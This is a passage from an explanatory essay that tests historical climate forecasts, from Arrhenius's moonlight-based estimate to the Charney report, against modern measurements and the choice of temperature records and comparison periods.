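The same calculation for the whole ocean, which holds nearly 60 times as much carbon as the air, gives 480 tonnes of added carbon dioxide in the water for every 100 in the air. That is about five-sixths of the total, as Högbom calculated in the 1890s. He was roughly right about where the gas will end up after thousands of years, when the ocean has fully mixed, but his figure was no use for a century-long forecast.

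Bolin and Eriksson also assumed that industry would grow exponentially, and forecast that carbon dioxide would rise about 25 per cent by 2000. AIP describes this as much faster than anyone had suggested before.

### Keeling's measurements

Nobody could test these forecasts without reliable measurements. Callendar had collected readings from the nineteenth century on and concluded that carbon dioxide had risen by about 10 per cent, but most meteorologists distrusted the data because a nearby factory or forest could change a reading. In the 1950s a Scandinavian group set up 15 stations, whose readings differed by as much as a factor of two.

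Charles David Keeling thought he could remove the noise in carbon dioxide measurements with better instruments and cleaner air. Revelle and Suess hired him, hoping for a survey of the world's carbon dioxide that someone could repeat in about twenty years. Keeling set up infrared gas analysers near the top of Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and in Antarctica, far from factories and forests. A single reading had a relative accuracy of about 0.1 ppm. By 1960, with only two full years of Antarctic data, he reported that the concentration was rising.

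The first years of this record showed that the ocean was not absorbing most of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Carbon dioxide in the air rose by 1.36 per cent from 1958 through 1963, or about 0.23 per cent a year, while burning fuel was adding enough to raise it by about 0.45 per cent a year. About half of the added gas was staying in the air, three times the share that Arrhenius had assumed.

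Knowing that about half of the added carbon dioxide stayed in the air didn't explain where the other half went. Revelle's panel estimated that the ocean took up about 15 per cent of all the added gas, and that plants and soils took up most of the other gas that left the air. Scientists were still arguing about "missing" carbon in the early 1970s. Forecasters could still make predictions by assuming that half would keep staying in the air, but that share might have changed as emissions grew.

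The lack of earlier data also limits what anyone can check. Good measurements go back only to 1958, as Brewer points out in *Past and Future Atmospheric Concentrations of Carbon Dioxide*. For the earlier period, scientists now use air trapped in polar ice, which shows about 285 ppm in the middle of the nineteenth century and about 311 ppm in 1940, a rise of 9 per cent. Callendar's estimate of 10 per cent was nearly right, although he used poor data. Revelle's panel, counting only fossil fuels, had lowered it to 4 per cent.

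### The forecast for 2000 in the 1965 report

Revelle's panel combined Keeling's measurements with several growth rates for fuel use, which had grown by about 3.2 per cent a year over the previous century and by 5 per cent a year from 1954 to 1962. For each rate, the panel calculated how much carbon dioxide people would have released by 2000 and assumed that half would stay in the air. This gave a rise in the air's carbon dioxide of between 14 and 30 per cent. The panel adopted 25 per cent, based on a United Nations estimate of future energy needs.

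RenewEconomy's *A 50th anniversary few remember* judged the forecast to be on target because carbon dioxide rose by 15.5 per cent from 1965 to 2000. The comparison is faulty because the panel measured its forecast rise of 14 to 30 per cent from the nineteenth century, not from 1965. The panel estimated that carbon dioxide had already risen by about 8 per cent by 1965, so we can convert its figures to the later starting date.

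| Growth in fuel use after 1959 | Rise by 2000, counted from the nineteenth century | Same forecast, counted from 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 3.2 per cent a year | 21 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 5 per cent a year | 29 per cent | 20 per cent |
| United Nations estimate (adopted) | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |
| **What happened** | **30 per cent** | **15.5 per cent** |

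The forecast the panel adopted was almost exactly right about the rise in carbon dioxide concentration after 1965. It was too low for the total rise since the nineteenth century, because the panel underestimated how much the concentration had already risen by 1965. The comparison from 1965 is the fairer test, since the earlier rise wasn't part of the forecast.

Part of the success was luck, because the panel overestimated fossil fuel emissions and underestimated how much carbon dioxide in the air would rise for each tonne emitted, and the two errors cancelled. The adopted figure implies that people would release about 780 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1965 and 2000, but they released roughly 700 billion. The panel also thought that fossil fuels were the only important source, and that the amount in the air would rise by half of what they released. People were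 also clearing forests, and the amount rose by about 55 per cent of fossil fuel emissions.

### Too much carbon dioxide after 1970

Most of the later projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked overestimated the concentration of carbon dioxide, whereas Arrhenius had underestimated its growth. Some were too high by as much as 40 ppm, and some had carbon dioxide rising up to twice as fast as it did. Among the projections from the 1970s, only Mitchell's matched the observed growth. Rasool and Schneider projected a rise of 10 per cent in 30 years, but the actual rise from 1971 to 2001 was about 14 per cent.

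The main reason is that fossil fuel emissions grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 2000, down from about 4.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and some of its allies, and the price of crude oil roughly quadrupled within months. Emissions barely changed for two years, began growing again, then fell for three years after the Iranian revolution of 1979 pushed prices up a second time. High prices led people to use less oil and some governments to build nuclear power stations. The world economy also grew more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s.

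The next table uses the doubling formula's method to show how much difference this made. It starts from 1973, when the air held about 330 ppm of carbon dioxide and people released about 17 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. Like the invented example in the first section, it converts emissions to ppm by assuming half the gas stays in the air.

| Growth in emissions after 1973 | Concentration in 2000 | Concentration in 2017 |
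|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent a year | 366 ppm | 397 ppm |
| 3 per cent a year | 374 ppm | 427 ppm |
| 4.5 per cent a year | 385 ppm | 474 ppm |
| **Observed** | **370 ppm** | **407 ppm** |

The observed figures are a little above the first row because of forest clearing and because emissions grew faster again after 2000. Extending the growth of the 1950s and 1960s would have given a figure only 15 ppm too high in 2000 but 67 ppm too high in 2017. An error in the growth rate adds up over decades, so it had less effect on projections that ended in 2000.

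This also means that the oil shock alone would not explain an overshoot of 40 ppm by 2000. Another possible error is confusion about the starting date. A 25 per cent rise from the nineteenth-century level gives about 356 ppm, but the same rise from the 1970 level of about 325 ppm gives 406 ppm, which is 36 ppm too high for 2000 and a rise almost twice as fast as the real one. It is a guess that any forecaster made this mistake. Many projections from the 1980s were also too high, although forecasters could see that growth had slowed. Some of them may have thought the slowdown was temporary.

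Forecasters could avoid relying on a single emissions path. The first question in the US National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations* was what concentrations to expect "for given rates of combustion". Hansen similarly used three scenarios in 1988. Hausfather and colleagues found that two of these, A and B, were the only projections from the 1980s close to the observed carbon dioxide. The errors in those two scenarios were mostly in other gases, such as methane and chlorofluorocarbons.

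## Checking the calculated response to a doubling of carbon dioxide

A prediction of warming depends on how much carbon dioxide the air will hold and how much warming that will cause. Scientists usually express the warming response as the equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the IPCC now puts at about 3 °C. Some early estimates came close to this figure partly because one large error offset another, so the method behind each estimate needs checking as well as the result.

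### Arrhenius and the moonlight

To explain the ice ages, Arrhenius needed to know how strongly carbon dioxide absorbs infrared from a body as cool as the Earth. Nobody had measured this, and he explained in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896) that he couldn't afford the apparatus. He used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of moonlight instead.

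Langley had been trying to find the temperature of the Moon. He passed its light through a prism of rock salt, which is transparent to infrared, and measured the heat in 21 groups of rays on many nights, with the Moon at different heights. Light from a low Moon crosses more air, and so more carbon dioxide, and on a humid night it also crosses more water vapour. By comparing 24 sets of readings, Arrhenius estimated how much each gas weakened each group of rays. For one group, he found that the carbon dioxide in a vertical column of air removed 6.6 per cent of the heat, and that a standard amount of water vapour removed 22.5 per cent.

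The data were messy because the amounts of carbon dioxide and water vapor tended to rise together and the readings drifted over time for reasons Arrhenius could only guess at. In three of the 42 cases, the best fit implied that a gas made the rays stronger. He called this "a physical absurdity" and set the absorption to zero.

He then worked out the balance of heat. He treated the atmosphere as a single layer that absorbs a fraction *e* of the infrared from the ground and radiates equally up and down. The ground and the air must each lose as much heat as they gain. If we leave out winds and the sunlight that the air absorbs, the two balances combine into one line:

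absorbed sunlight = (1 − *e*/2) × σ*T*⁴

In a simple model that treats the atmosphere as a single layer, the heat sent to space is σ*T*⁴(1 − *e*/2), where *T* is the temperature of the ground in kelvins, σ is a constant and *e* is the fraction of the ground's infrared radiation that the air absorbs. When *e* rises, the ground has to get hotter to send the same heat to space. Arrhenius put the average *e* at 0.785. If extra gas raised it to 0.87, ground at 15 °C would warm by about 5.3 °C.

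Arrhenius knew that treating the atmosphere as a single layer was too simple. He estimated that the air absorbing the ground's heat lies about 230 metres up, while the air radiating to space lies about 15 kilometres up and is 42 °C colder. Allowing for this increased the calculated warming, but allowing for clouds reduced it by nearly as much, so he kept the simple formula.

For each place and season he then went through these steps:

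1. He found *e* from the present temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide.
2. He changed the carbon dioxide, left the water vapour alone, and calculated the new temperature.
3. He assumed that relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, would stay the same. Warmer air would then contain more vapour, so he raised the vapour and calculated the temperature again.
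4. He repeated the adjustment until the answer settled, which usually took one more round.

Arrhenius calculated 250 temperature changes by hand, covering four seasons and 13 bands of latitude, each ten degrees wide. He compared the carbon dioxide level of his day with five others, ranging from two-thirds of it to three times as much. For a doubling, he found that the yearly average temperature rose by 4.95 to 6.05 °C, depending on the latitude. Weighting the bands by area gives an average of 5.4 °C. He also noticed that raising carbon dioxide by half warmed the Earth about as much as cutting it by a third cooled it, because the effect depends on the ratio of the new concentration to the old. In his 1908 book he lowered the figure for a doubling to 4 °C.

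### Why 5 to 6 °C was too high

Langley's moonlight measurements did not extend to wavelengths near 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), where carbon dioxide absorbs the Earth's infrared most strongly. Arrhenius thought they did, because he had extended the known relation between a ray's angle and its wavelength in a straight line. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, describe how the French climate scientist Jean-Louis Dufresne found the mistake more than a century later. Arrhenius's figures for water vapour were fairly good, but those for carbon dioxide were very different from the real ones and made his calculated warming much too large.

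Arrhenius treated the atmosphere as a single layer, which biased his estimate of warming low. Most water vapour lies near the ground, and carbon dioxide has its greatest effect in the cold, dry air high above it. His single layer in effect put too much vapour high up, where it masked the influence of carbon dioxide. Archer and Pierrehumbert put modern absorption data into his model and got only about 1 °C of warming per doubling. They also say that his absorption data in a modern model with many layers would give warming per doubling far above the IPCC's range.

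Other omissions lowered his figure. He expected melting snow to add important warming, because bare ground reflects less sunlight, but he left this out of the table. He also assumed that clouds would not change.

The moonlight Langley measured had passed through about 1.1 to 2.25 times the carbon dioxide in a vertical column of air. Arrhenius warned readers that only his results for two-thirds and one and a half times the amount of carbon dioxide then in the air lay within the range of these data. The others, including the result for a doubling, were extrapolations, and he thought they were too high.

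Archer and Pierrehumbert call Arrhenius's result "more lucky than right", which is a little generous, since 5.4 °C is nearly twice the modern best estimate. He did better on the ice age, which was the question he cared about. Geologists had inferred that the middle latitudes were 4 to 5 °C colder then, and he calculated that carbon dioxide would have had to fall to between 55 and 62 per cent of its level in his day. That is 165 to 186 ppm, using his figure of 300 ppm for the level in his day. Measurements of air trapped in polar ice have since given 180 to 200 ppm. But Arrhenius attributed all the cooling to carbon dioxide, when the ice sheets caused much of it by reflecting sunlight. His answer was close because he also overestimated how sensitive temperature is to carbon dioxide, which made up for leaving out the ice.

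### The saturation objection

Ångström's tube experiment, in which the absorption by carbon dioxide looked saturated, persuaded most scientists that Arrhenius was wrong. Ångström added that water vapour, which is far more plentiful, absorbed the same wavelengths. Arrhenius replied with a paper arguing that the high, dry layers of air were what mattered, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1951 the American Meteorological Society's main reference work still described the carbon dioxide theory as abandoned because of water vapour, according to the AIP history.

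A simple calculation shows why saturation doesn't prevent warming. It treats the air as one layer that lets all sunlight through and absorbs all infrared. The Earth has to send 239 watts per square metre to space, and all of it must come from the layer. The layer radiates equally up and down, so the ground receives 239 watts from the sun and 239 from the air. To radiate all 478, the ground must be at about 30 °C.

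Now add enough gas to make a second layer just like the first. The top layer still sends 239 watts up and 239 down, so the lower layer has to supply it with 478. The lower layer sends the same amount to the ground, which now receives 717 watts and warms to about 62 °C. The air absorbed 100 per cent of the ground's infrared in both cases, so a measurement like Ångström's would have found no difference at all. (The real Earth is cooler than either, because some infrared escapes directly and rising air carries heat upward.)

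Ångström was also wrong about the facts. At about 300 ppm, carbon dioxide's absorption is saturated only between about 13.5 and 17 micrometres. Archer and Pierrehumbert calculate that absorption would still not be complete with 10,000 times as much carbon dioxide. Water vapour does not completely block the same wavelengths either. The broad bands that early instruments recorded are clusters of narrow lines, with gaps between them in the thin upper air. Infrared can pass through the gaps in the water vapour lines unless carbon dioxide absorbs it. There is also very little water vapour at that height.

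Langley's moonlight readings, which Arrhenius used, also gave some evidence against saturation. They showed that light from a low Moon, which passes through more air, lost more heat than light from a high one. If the air had already been absorbing all it could, the loss would have been the same. But the readings missed the main carbon dioxide band, so they couldn't show whether absorption there was saturated.

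The American physicist Edward Hulburt came close to the right method in 1931. Using better absorption data and allowing for rising air, he calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 4 °C. However, he left out the extra water vapour, and his treatment of absorption was crude. AIP's *Basic Radiation Calculations* (2024) attributes his agreement with Arrhenius largely to coincidence. Nobody took notice of his paper, which appeared in a physics journal that few meteorologists read.

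### Balancing the ground alone

In the 1950s Gilbert Plass, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, had a digital computer and laboratory measurements of the 15-micrometre band, neither of which was available to Arrhenius. He calculated the flow of infrared layer by layer through the atmosphere and showed that the saturation argument was wrong. In *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change* (1956), he reported that, if nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 3.6 °C and halving it would cool the surface by 3.8 °C.

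Plass's figure for a doubling falls inside the modern range by coincidence. He left out the extra water vapour, and without any feedbacks a doubling causes only about 1 °C of warming, because a planet that radiates 239 watts per square metre has to warm by about that much to radiate 3.7 more. His answer was more than three times too high for warming without feedbacks, but it matches modern estimates because feedbacks roughly triple the real warming.

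Plass went wrong by balancing heat only at the ground. More carbon dioxide in the air sends more infrared down, and he asked how much the ground would have to warm to radiate the extra away. But the ground also loses about 104 watts per square metre, by the figures in the first section, through rising warm air and evaporating water. This flow changes as the ground warms, but Plass ignored it, and Arrhenius and most others had assumed it was fixed.

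The German meteorologist Fritz Möller tried to improve on Plass in 1963. With the amount of water vapour fixed, he calculated a warming of 1.5 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. He then kept relative humidity constant instead, as Arrhenius had done, which corrected Plass's most obvious omission. This calculation produced what Möller called "almost arbitrary temperature changes".

An example with some invented numbers shows how this can happen. Near 15 °C, the ground radiates about 5.4 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms, but warmer, moister air also sends more infrared back down. Suppose the ground must lose 4 extra watts per square metre, and the downward infrared increases by 5.0 watts per degree. The ground then loses only 0.4 watts more for each degree, so it has to warm by 10 °C. If the downward infrared increases by 5.3 watts per degree, the ground has to warm by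 40 °C. If it increases by 5.5 watts, the formula gives an absurd cooling of 40 °C. Small changes in the assumptions have such a large effect because the ground's extra gain and extra loss are nearly equal.

Möller didn't believe the extreme results. He calculated that a 1 per cent increase in cloudiness would cancel the warming from 10 per cent more carbon dioxide, and concluded that the whole theory was "very questionable". John Mitchell, a British climate scientist, describes the problem in Carbon Brief's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*. By 1963 scientists used better absorption data and more atmospheric layers than Arrhenius had, but their answers still depended heavily on their assumptions.

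### Manabe and Wetherald balance the whole column

Manabe and Wetherald solved the problem in 1967 by asking when the whole column of air and the ground beneath it would be in balance with space. They worked with a single column that stood for the average atmosphere, and a computer adjusted its temperatures step by step:

1. It calculated how much heat each layer gained and lost through sunlight and infrared, allowing for water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone, and changed the layer's temperature accordingly.
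2. Wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, it mixed the heat upward until the fall was 6.5 °C. This stood in for all the complicated ways in which rising air carries heat.
3. It reset the water vapour to keep relative humidity constant.
4. It repeated the steps until the column was sending as much energy to space as it absorbed from the sun.

Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, explain why Manabe's radiative–convective calculation worked when earlier calculations hadn't. If the ground becomes even slightly warmer than the air above it, evaporation and rising air quickly carry the extra heat away. Each degree of difference between the ground and the air increases this heat flow about ten times as much as each degree of warming in both increases radiation to space. The ground therefore can't warm much without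 the air, and the amount of warming depends on how much both must warm to radiate the extra energy to space. Rising air then carries away enough heat to keep the ground's energy in balance.

This also removed Möller's runaway warming. The Earth sends more heat to space for each degree it warms, and extra water vapour reduces that increase by only about half. A doubling of carbon dioxide therefore causes about twice as much warming as it would without the extra vapour. Manabe and Wetherald got about 1.3 °C with the amount of water vapour fixed and 2.4 °C with relative humidity fixed, for average cloudiness.

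Balancing energy for the whole column of air, rather than for the ground alone, can reverse the sign of an effect. When air holds more water vapour, it absorbs more sunlight. Some of that sunlight would otherwise have been reflected to space by the ground or clouds, so the column as a whole gains energy and the ground warms with it. A calculation for the ground alone would show cooling, because less sunlight reaches the ground. Rasool and Schneider left out this absorption of sunlight by water vapour in 1971.

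Earlier scientists had used each part of the method. Jeevanjee and colleagues compared eight papers from 1931 to 1967 and found that only Manabe and Wetherald combined rising air, energy balance at the top of the atmosphere, detailed absorption data and constant relative humidity. Hulburt's paper lacked two of these, and Möller's 1963 paper lacked the other two.

The model's clouds, snow and ice did not respond to warming, though their responses probably add to it. The model also contained errors in the radiation calculation, which Manabe corrected in 1971. These errors made the warming too large, which partly made up for the missing feedbacks. This matters most for the model's figure for a cloudless sky, which was close to 3 °C. Jeevanjee and colleagues point out that this figure looks accurate today because the mistakes offset each other.

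The assumption of constant relative humidity has held up better, and scientists can check it directly, which they can't do with the sensitivity. By 2009, according to AIP, satellite measurements showed that the assumption described the global atmosphere very closely. This supports Manabe and Wetherald more strongly than the closeness of their final figure to later estimates, because it tests a part of the calculation that they could have got wrong.

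Some scientists repeated the earlier mistake. In 1979 Reginald Newell and Thomas Dopplick used an energy balance for the tropics to suggest that the accepted models exaggerated the warming about tenfold. Soon afterwards Sherwood Idso, a scientist at a US government water laboratory, calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause only about a tenth of a degree of warming. Schneider and other modellers replied that Newell and Dopplick had ignored the flow of heat from the tropics towards the poles, and that Idso's method didn't conserve energy.

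### The Charney report

A model of a single column of air can't show how snow retreats or how clouds change from place to place. In 1975 Manabe and Wetherald published the first calculation of the response to a doubling of carbon dioxide with a three-dimensional model, which divides the whole atmosphere into many columns that exchange air. By 1979 several such calculations existed, and the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences whether they could be trusted.

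In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues wrote that they did not feel competent to predict the world economy. They therefore asked how the climate would respond if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule, so the response they calculated does not depend on a forecast of fuel use.

The panel estimated the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 4 watts per square metre, give or take 25 per cent. The modern figure is 3.93. The more realistic models gave between 2 and 3.5 °C of warming. The panel looked for anything that might make the warming negligible, such as an increase in low cloud, but found nothing strong enough to cancel the effect of water vapour. It settled on 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way, a wider range than the models gave, to allow for mistakes they might share.

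Agreement between one-dimensional and three-dimensional models supported the calculated warming. AIP notes that the one-dimensional models gave a warming only about 20 per cent below the best three-dimensional ones. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because modellers often copied the radiation calculations from one-dimensional models into three-dimensional ones, so an error in the first could carry over to the second.

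Charney and colleagues also corrected most scientists' assumption that only the top 70 metres or so of the ocean would warm quickly, and that the air would catch up with it in about a decade. The panel thought deeper water would take up much more heat and delay the warming by several decades.

The panel's main weakness was its reliance on models. The IPCC's current estimate also uses the warming measured since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates, neither of which was good enough in 1979. With this evidence, the best estimate has stayed at 3 °C and the width of the likely range has halved, from 3 °C to 1.5 °C.

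### Old estimates against the modern range

The table compares each estimate with the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

| Calculation | What had to balance | Did water vapour rise with warming? | Warming per doubling | Compared with 2.5–4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | Ground and one layer of air | Yes | 5 to 6 °C | Too high |
| Hulburt, 1931 | Whole column | No | About 4 °C | At the upper edge |
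| Plass, 1956 | Ground only | No | 3.6 °C | Inside |
| Möller, 1963 | Ground only | No | 1.5 °C | Too low |
| Möller, 1963, second attempt | Ground only | Yes | Almost any value | No usable answer |
| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | Whole column | Yes | 2.4 °C | Just below |
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | Whole atmosphere, in three dimensions | Yes | 3 °C (1.5 to 4.5) | Inside, with a wider range |
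| IPCC, 2021 | Models, measured warming and ancient climates | Yes | 3 °C (2.5 to 4) | |

Plass's final figure was at least as accurate as Manabe and Wetherald's. Both were about 0.6 °C from the modern best estimate, and only Plass's is inside the range used here. But Plass's method could have given almost any answer, while modellers still build on Manabe and Wetherald's. The IPCC also gives a wider range, 2 to 5 °C, which it considers very likely to contain the true value. Manabe and Wetherald's figure is inside that range, but Arrhenius's 5.4 °C is still outside it.

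These verdicts all compare an old estimate with a newer one, because nobody has observed a doubling and the climate has not fully adjusted even to the rise so far. If the modern estimate is wrong, the verdicts are wrong too. The modern estimate is also not fully independent of the older work, because it comes partly from models that descend from Manabe's. Its use of evidence from ancient climates and measured warming makes this less of a problem.

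One rough way to check the calculated response is to scale up the warming so far. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change* does this for the Charney report. In the forty years after the panel met, carbon dioxide rose by about 21 per cent and the Earth warmed by 0.66 °C. A 21 per cent rise is about 0.275 of a doubling, which implies 2.4 °C of warming for a full doubling. The article gives a rounder figure of about 2.5 °C.

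The calculation leaves out two things, so the agreement is not a direct confirmation. The ocean was still taking up heat, so the warming was smaller than it will eventually be, which makes the sensitivity look too low. Methane and other gases also contributed to the warming, which makes the sensitivity look too high. With the IPCC's transient climate response of 1.8 °C, carbon dioxide alone would account for about 0.5 °C of the 0.66 °C.

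The ocean will still be taking up heat when carbon dioxide reaches twice its 1750 level, so the temperature that year will not show the equilibrium warming either.

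## Choosing the observations and the period to compare

Thermometer records cover about 150 years, so anyone can compare the dated predictions with them. The comparison requires choosing a temperature record and a first and last year. Using a different record usually changes the result only a little, but using different years can turn a success into a failure.

### Callendar's 147 stations

To argue in 1938 that carbon dioxide was warming the Earth, Guy Callendar first had to show that the Earth had warmed. He was a steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, and according to the blog Climate Lab Book he did all the calculations by hand.

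According to the IPCC (2007), Callendar examined about 200 weather station records and averaged 147 of them. He rejected the records he thought unreliable and dropped two from the Arctic because he had none from the Antarctic to balance them. This explains why the abstract of *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (Callendar, 1938) gives 200 stations, while *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) gives 147.

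Callendar's average covered land between 60°S and 60°N and rose by about 0.005 °C a year over half a century, or roughly 0.25 °C in all. AIP's *The Modern Temperature Trend* (2025) gives close to half a degree, which doesn't fit that rate. Hawkins and Jones compared Callendar's figures with a modern land record that uses more than 2,000 stations by 1935. The trends agreed closely, and the yearly variations had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Callendar's *Temperature fluctuations and trends over the earth* (1961) used over 400 stations to build a longer record, for which the correlation was 0.92.

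This small number of stations was enough because unusual warmth or cold tends to spread over large areas. A warm year in Paris is usually a warm year in Brussels, so adding a thermometer in Brussels provides little new information. Hawkins and Jones say that about 50 well-spaced stations can give a reliable yearly average temperature for the globe.

Callendar also compared city stations with rural ones to check whether growing cities had caused the warming, and found no difference. His samples were small, but later studies also found that urban growth has only a minor effect on the global average.

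He was less successful in explaining the warming. He calculated that carbon dioxide was adding 0.003 °C a year, more than half of what he observed. In *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), Archer and Pierrehumbert write that scientists now think the human influence did not rise above natural variability until the 1970s. An accurate temperature record therefore doesn't by itself show that a theory about the cause of the warming is right.

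### Adding the sea

Callendar had no readings from the oceans, which cover about 70 per cent of the Earth. Jones, Wigley and Wright (1986), in *Global temperature variations between 1861 and 1984*, published the first comprehensive record of land and sea temperatures combined. They found marked warming up to 1940, fairly steady temperatures until the mid-1970s, and then rapid warming.

Philip Jones, who worked on that record, describes how researchers build such records today. Jones (2016), in *The Reliability of Global and Hemispheric Surface Temperature Records*, covers four main groups, which differ in detail but broadly do the following:

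1. They check the readings from each land station and correct for sudden jumps, for example when someone moved the thermometer.
2. They subtract each place's own average over a reference period, such as 1961–1990, so that only the change remains. Without this step, closing a station on a cold mountain would look like warming.
3. They average the changes within boxes on a map, often five degrees of latitude by five of longitude.
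4. They do the same for the sea, using water temperatures from ships and buoys, and combine the two sets of boxes.
5. They average all the boxes, giving larger boxes more weight.

Researchers use the temperature of the water instead of the air above it because the sun heats a ship's deck, which makes daytime air readings too warm. To measure the water, most crews until about 1940 hauled up a bucket of it and put a thermometer in. Canvas buckets were common, and evaporation on deck cooled the water inside them. Later crews mostly measured the water that cooled the ship's engines. To make the two comparable, researchers raise the canvas-bucket readings from 1900 to 1941 by about 0.4 °C. Drifting buoys, which spread from the late 1980s, give readings 0.1 to 0.2 °C lower than ships do, so without a correction they would add a false cooling to the record.

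Hausfather and colleagues used five temperature records in their 2020 check of old projections. Four come from NASA, the US agency NOAA, Berkeley Earth, and a British partnership whose record is called HadCRUT4. For the fifth, Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way filled the gaps in HadCRUT4. The table gives the warming that Jones calculated from the first four, in °C per decade.

| Record | 1901–2014 | 1951–2014 | 1979–2014 |
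|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| NASA | 0.086 | 0.137 | 0.158 |
| NOAA | 0.084 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| NOAA, without corrections | 0.107 | 0.117 | 0.146 |
| Berkeley Earth | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.165 |

Scientists' corrections reduce the warming since 1901 in NOAA's record by about a fifth, mainly because of the adjustment for sea temperatures measured in buckets, although critics often suspect that corrections exaggerate the warming. The corrections increase the warming since 1951 by about a tenth and make almost no difference to the warming since 1979.

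The groups' results agree closely partly because they start from much the same readings. The agreement shows that their different methods matter little, but it can't reveal an error in the readings themselves. Berkeley Earth may be the most persuasive of the four because the physicist Richard Muller was an outspoken sceptic of the existing records when he founded the group. According to AIP, his team used more data and different methods and confirmed the earlier results.

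### Comparing air with water

Climate models calculate the air temperature near the surface everywhere, but the observed records mix air temperatures over land with water temperatures at sea. In the models, the air over the sea warms slightly faster than the water. Even a perfect model would therefore seem to warm too fast compared with the records.

Cowtan, Hausfather and colleagues (2015), in *Robust comparison of climate models with observations*, measured the size of this effect in 84 runs from 36 models. They calculated both the usual air temperature and a mixture like the one in the records. The mixture warmed about 95 per cent as much as the air, or about 91 per cent when they also copied the way record-keepers subtract a reference period.

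Melting sea ice lowers the recorded warming further. Suppose the air over a patch of Arctic ice averaged −20 °C in the reference period and now averages −12 °C, so the recorded warming there is 8 °C. When the ice melts, the record switches from air temperature to water temperature. The water was at about −1.8 °C under the ice and is now at −1 °C, so the recorded warming drops to 0.8 °C even though the place has become warmer.

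Hausfather and colleagues estimate that comparing the models' air temperatures with an observed mixture of air and sea-surface temperatures makes model trends about 7 per cent too high, give or take 5, over 1970 to 2017. A model that gives 0.20 °C per decade for the air would give about 0.19 for the mixture. They couldn't correct for this because the old models had no separate sea temperatures, so their check slightly overstates the error in projections with too much warming and slightly understates it in those with too little.

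For newer models, the correction was large relative to the gap between models and observations, because that gap was small. Cowtan and colleagues found that comparing like with like removed 38 per cent of the gap between the models and HadCRUT4 for 1975 to 2014. The argument is weakened because the size of the effect comes from the models being tested, and ship readings are too uncertain to show whether the real air and sea differ by the same amount.

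### The pause from the 1940s to the 1970s

The warming that Callendar had reported stopped soon after he published. In 1949 the climatologist C. E. P. Brooks wrote that the case for warming from carbon dioxide "has rather broken down in the last few years". J. Murray Mitchell's station records showed cooling after 1940. He knew that carbon dioxide was rising, and in 1961 he called the downturn "a curious enigma".

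In his 1961 paper, Callendar argued that the global pattern of warming didn't fit a brighter sun but could fit carbon dioxide if air took decades to mix between the hemispheres.

Temperatures between 1940 and 1975 were weak evidence against warming from carbon dioxide. The concentration rose from about 311 ppm to about 331 ppm, which is 0.09 of a doubling. With the IPCC's transient climate response of 1.8 °C per doubling, this would have warmed the Earth by only about 0.16 °C in 35 years, or less than 0.05 °C per decade. A fairly small cooling influence could hide that much warming.

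AIP names the growth of industrial haze as the most significant of these influences, and adds natural causes such as the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali and a slow cycle in the Pacific Ocean. Most of the haze and most of the cooling were in the Northern Hemisphere. Peterson and colleagues note that by 1976 researchers had found that thermometers in the Southern Hemisphere showed warming.

Part of the cooling was a measurement error. According to Jones, sea temperatures from 1945 to 1960 seem to be too low because many came from British naval ships, which apparently kept using canvas buckets. Researchers discovered this only in 2008, so anyone who tested the theory in 1975 had faulty observations as well as an unlucky period.

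From 1975 to 2025, carbon dioxide rose by 0.36 of a doubling. By the same calculation, that rise alone would cause about 0.13 °C of warming per decade, which is nearly three times the mid-century rate and much easier to detect.

### The slowdown after 1998

The second apparent failure came when the theory was already well established. According to the IPCC's 2013 figures, quoted in RealClimate (2013), a blog by climate scientists, the world warmed by 0.05 °C per decade from 1998 to 2012 (range −0.05 to 0.15), compared with 0.12 °C per decade from 1951 to 2012.

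The year 1998 is a poor starting point because a very strong El Niño made it exceptionally warm. The IPCC also calculated the trend for the 15 years beginning in 1995 and got 0.13 °C per decade.

Michaels, Knappenberger and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the consistency between short-term global temperature trends in observations*, used a better test of the slowdown that did not rely on one starting year. Patrick Michaels was a prominent sceptic of large future warming, but his co-authors included the climate modeller James Annan. They took 51 runs from the 20 models behind the IPCC's 2007 projections and calculated every trend of 5 to 15 years in the runs for 2001 to 2020. This gave a range of trends for each length, including the models' random variation, and they found where the observed trends fell within it. The observations end in December 2009.

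Typically, only 5 to 20 per cent of the model trends were as low as the observed trend or lower, and in some records fewer than 5 per cent were for the trends over 8, 12 and 13 years. NASA's record, which estimates temperatures for some places without stations, gave higher results than the others. Michaels and colleagues listed several possible explanations, including bad luck, errors in the observations, poor modelling of natural variability and climate sensitivities that were too high. They thought much of the difference probably came from the models.

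The method was sound, but the evidence was weaker than eleven trend lengths might suggest. The trends all ended in the same month, so a few cool years at the end lowered every trend. The models also produce such a result between one time in five and one time in twenty, which is not very rare.

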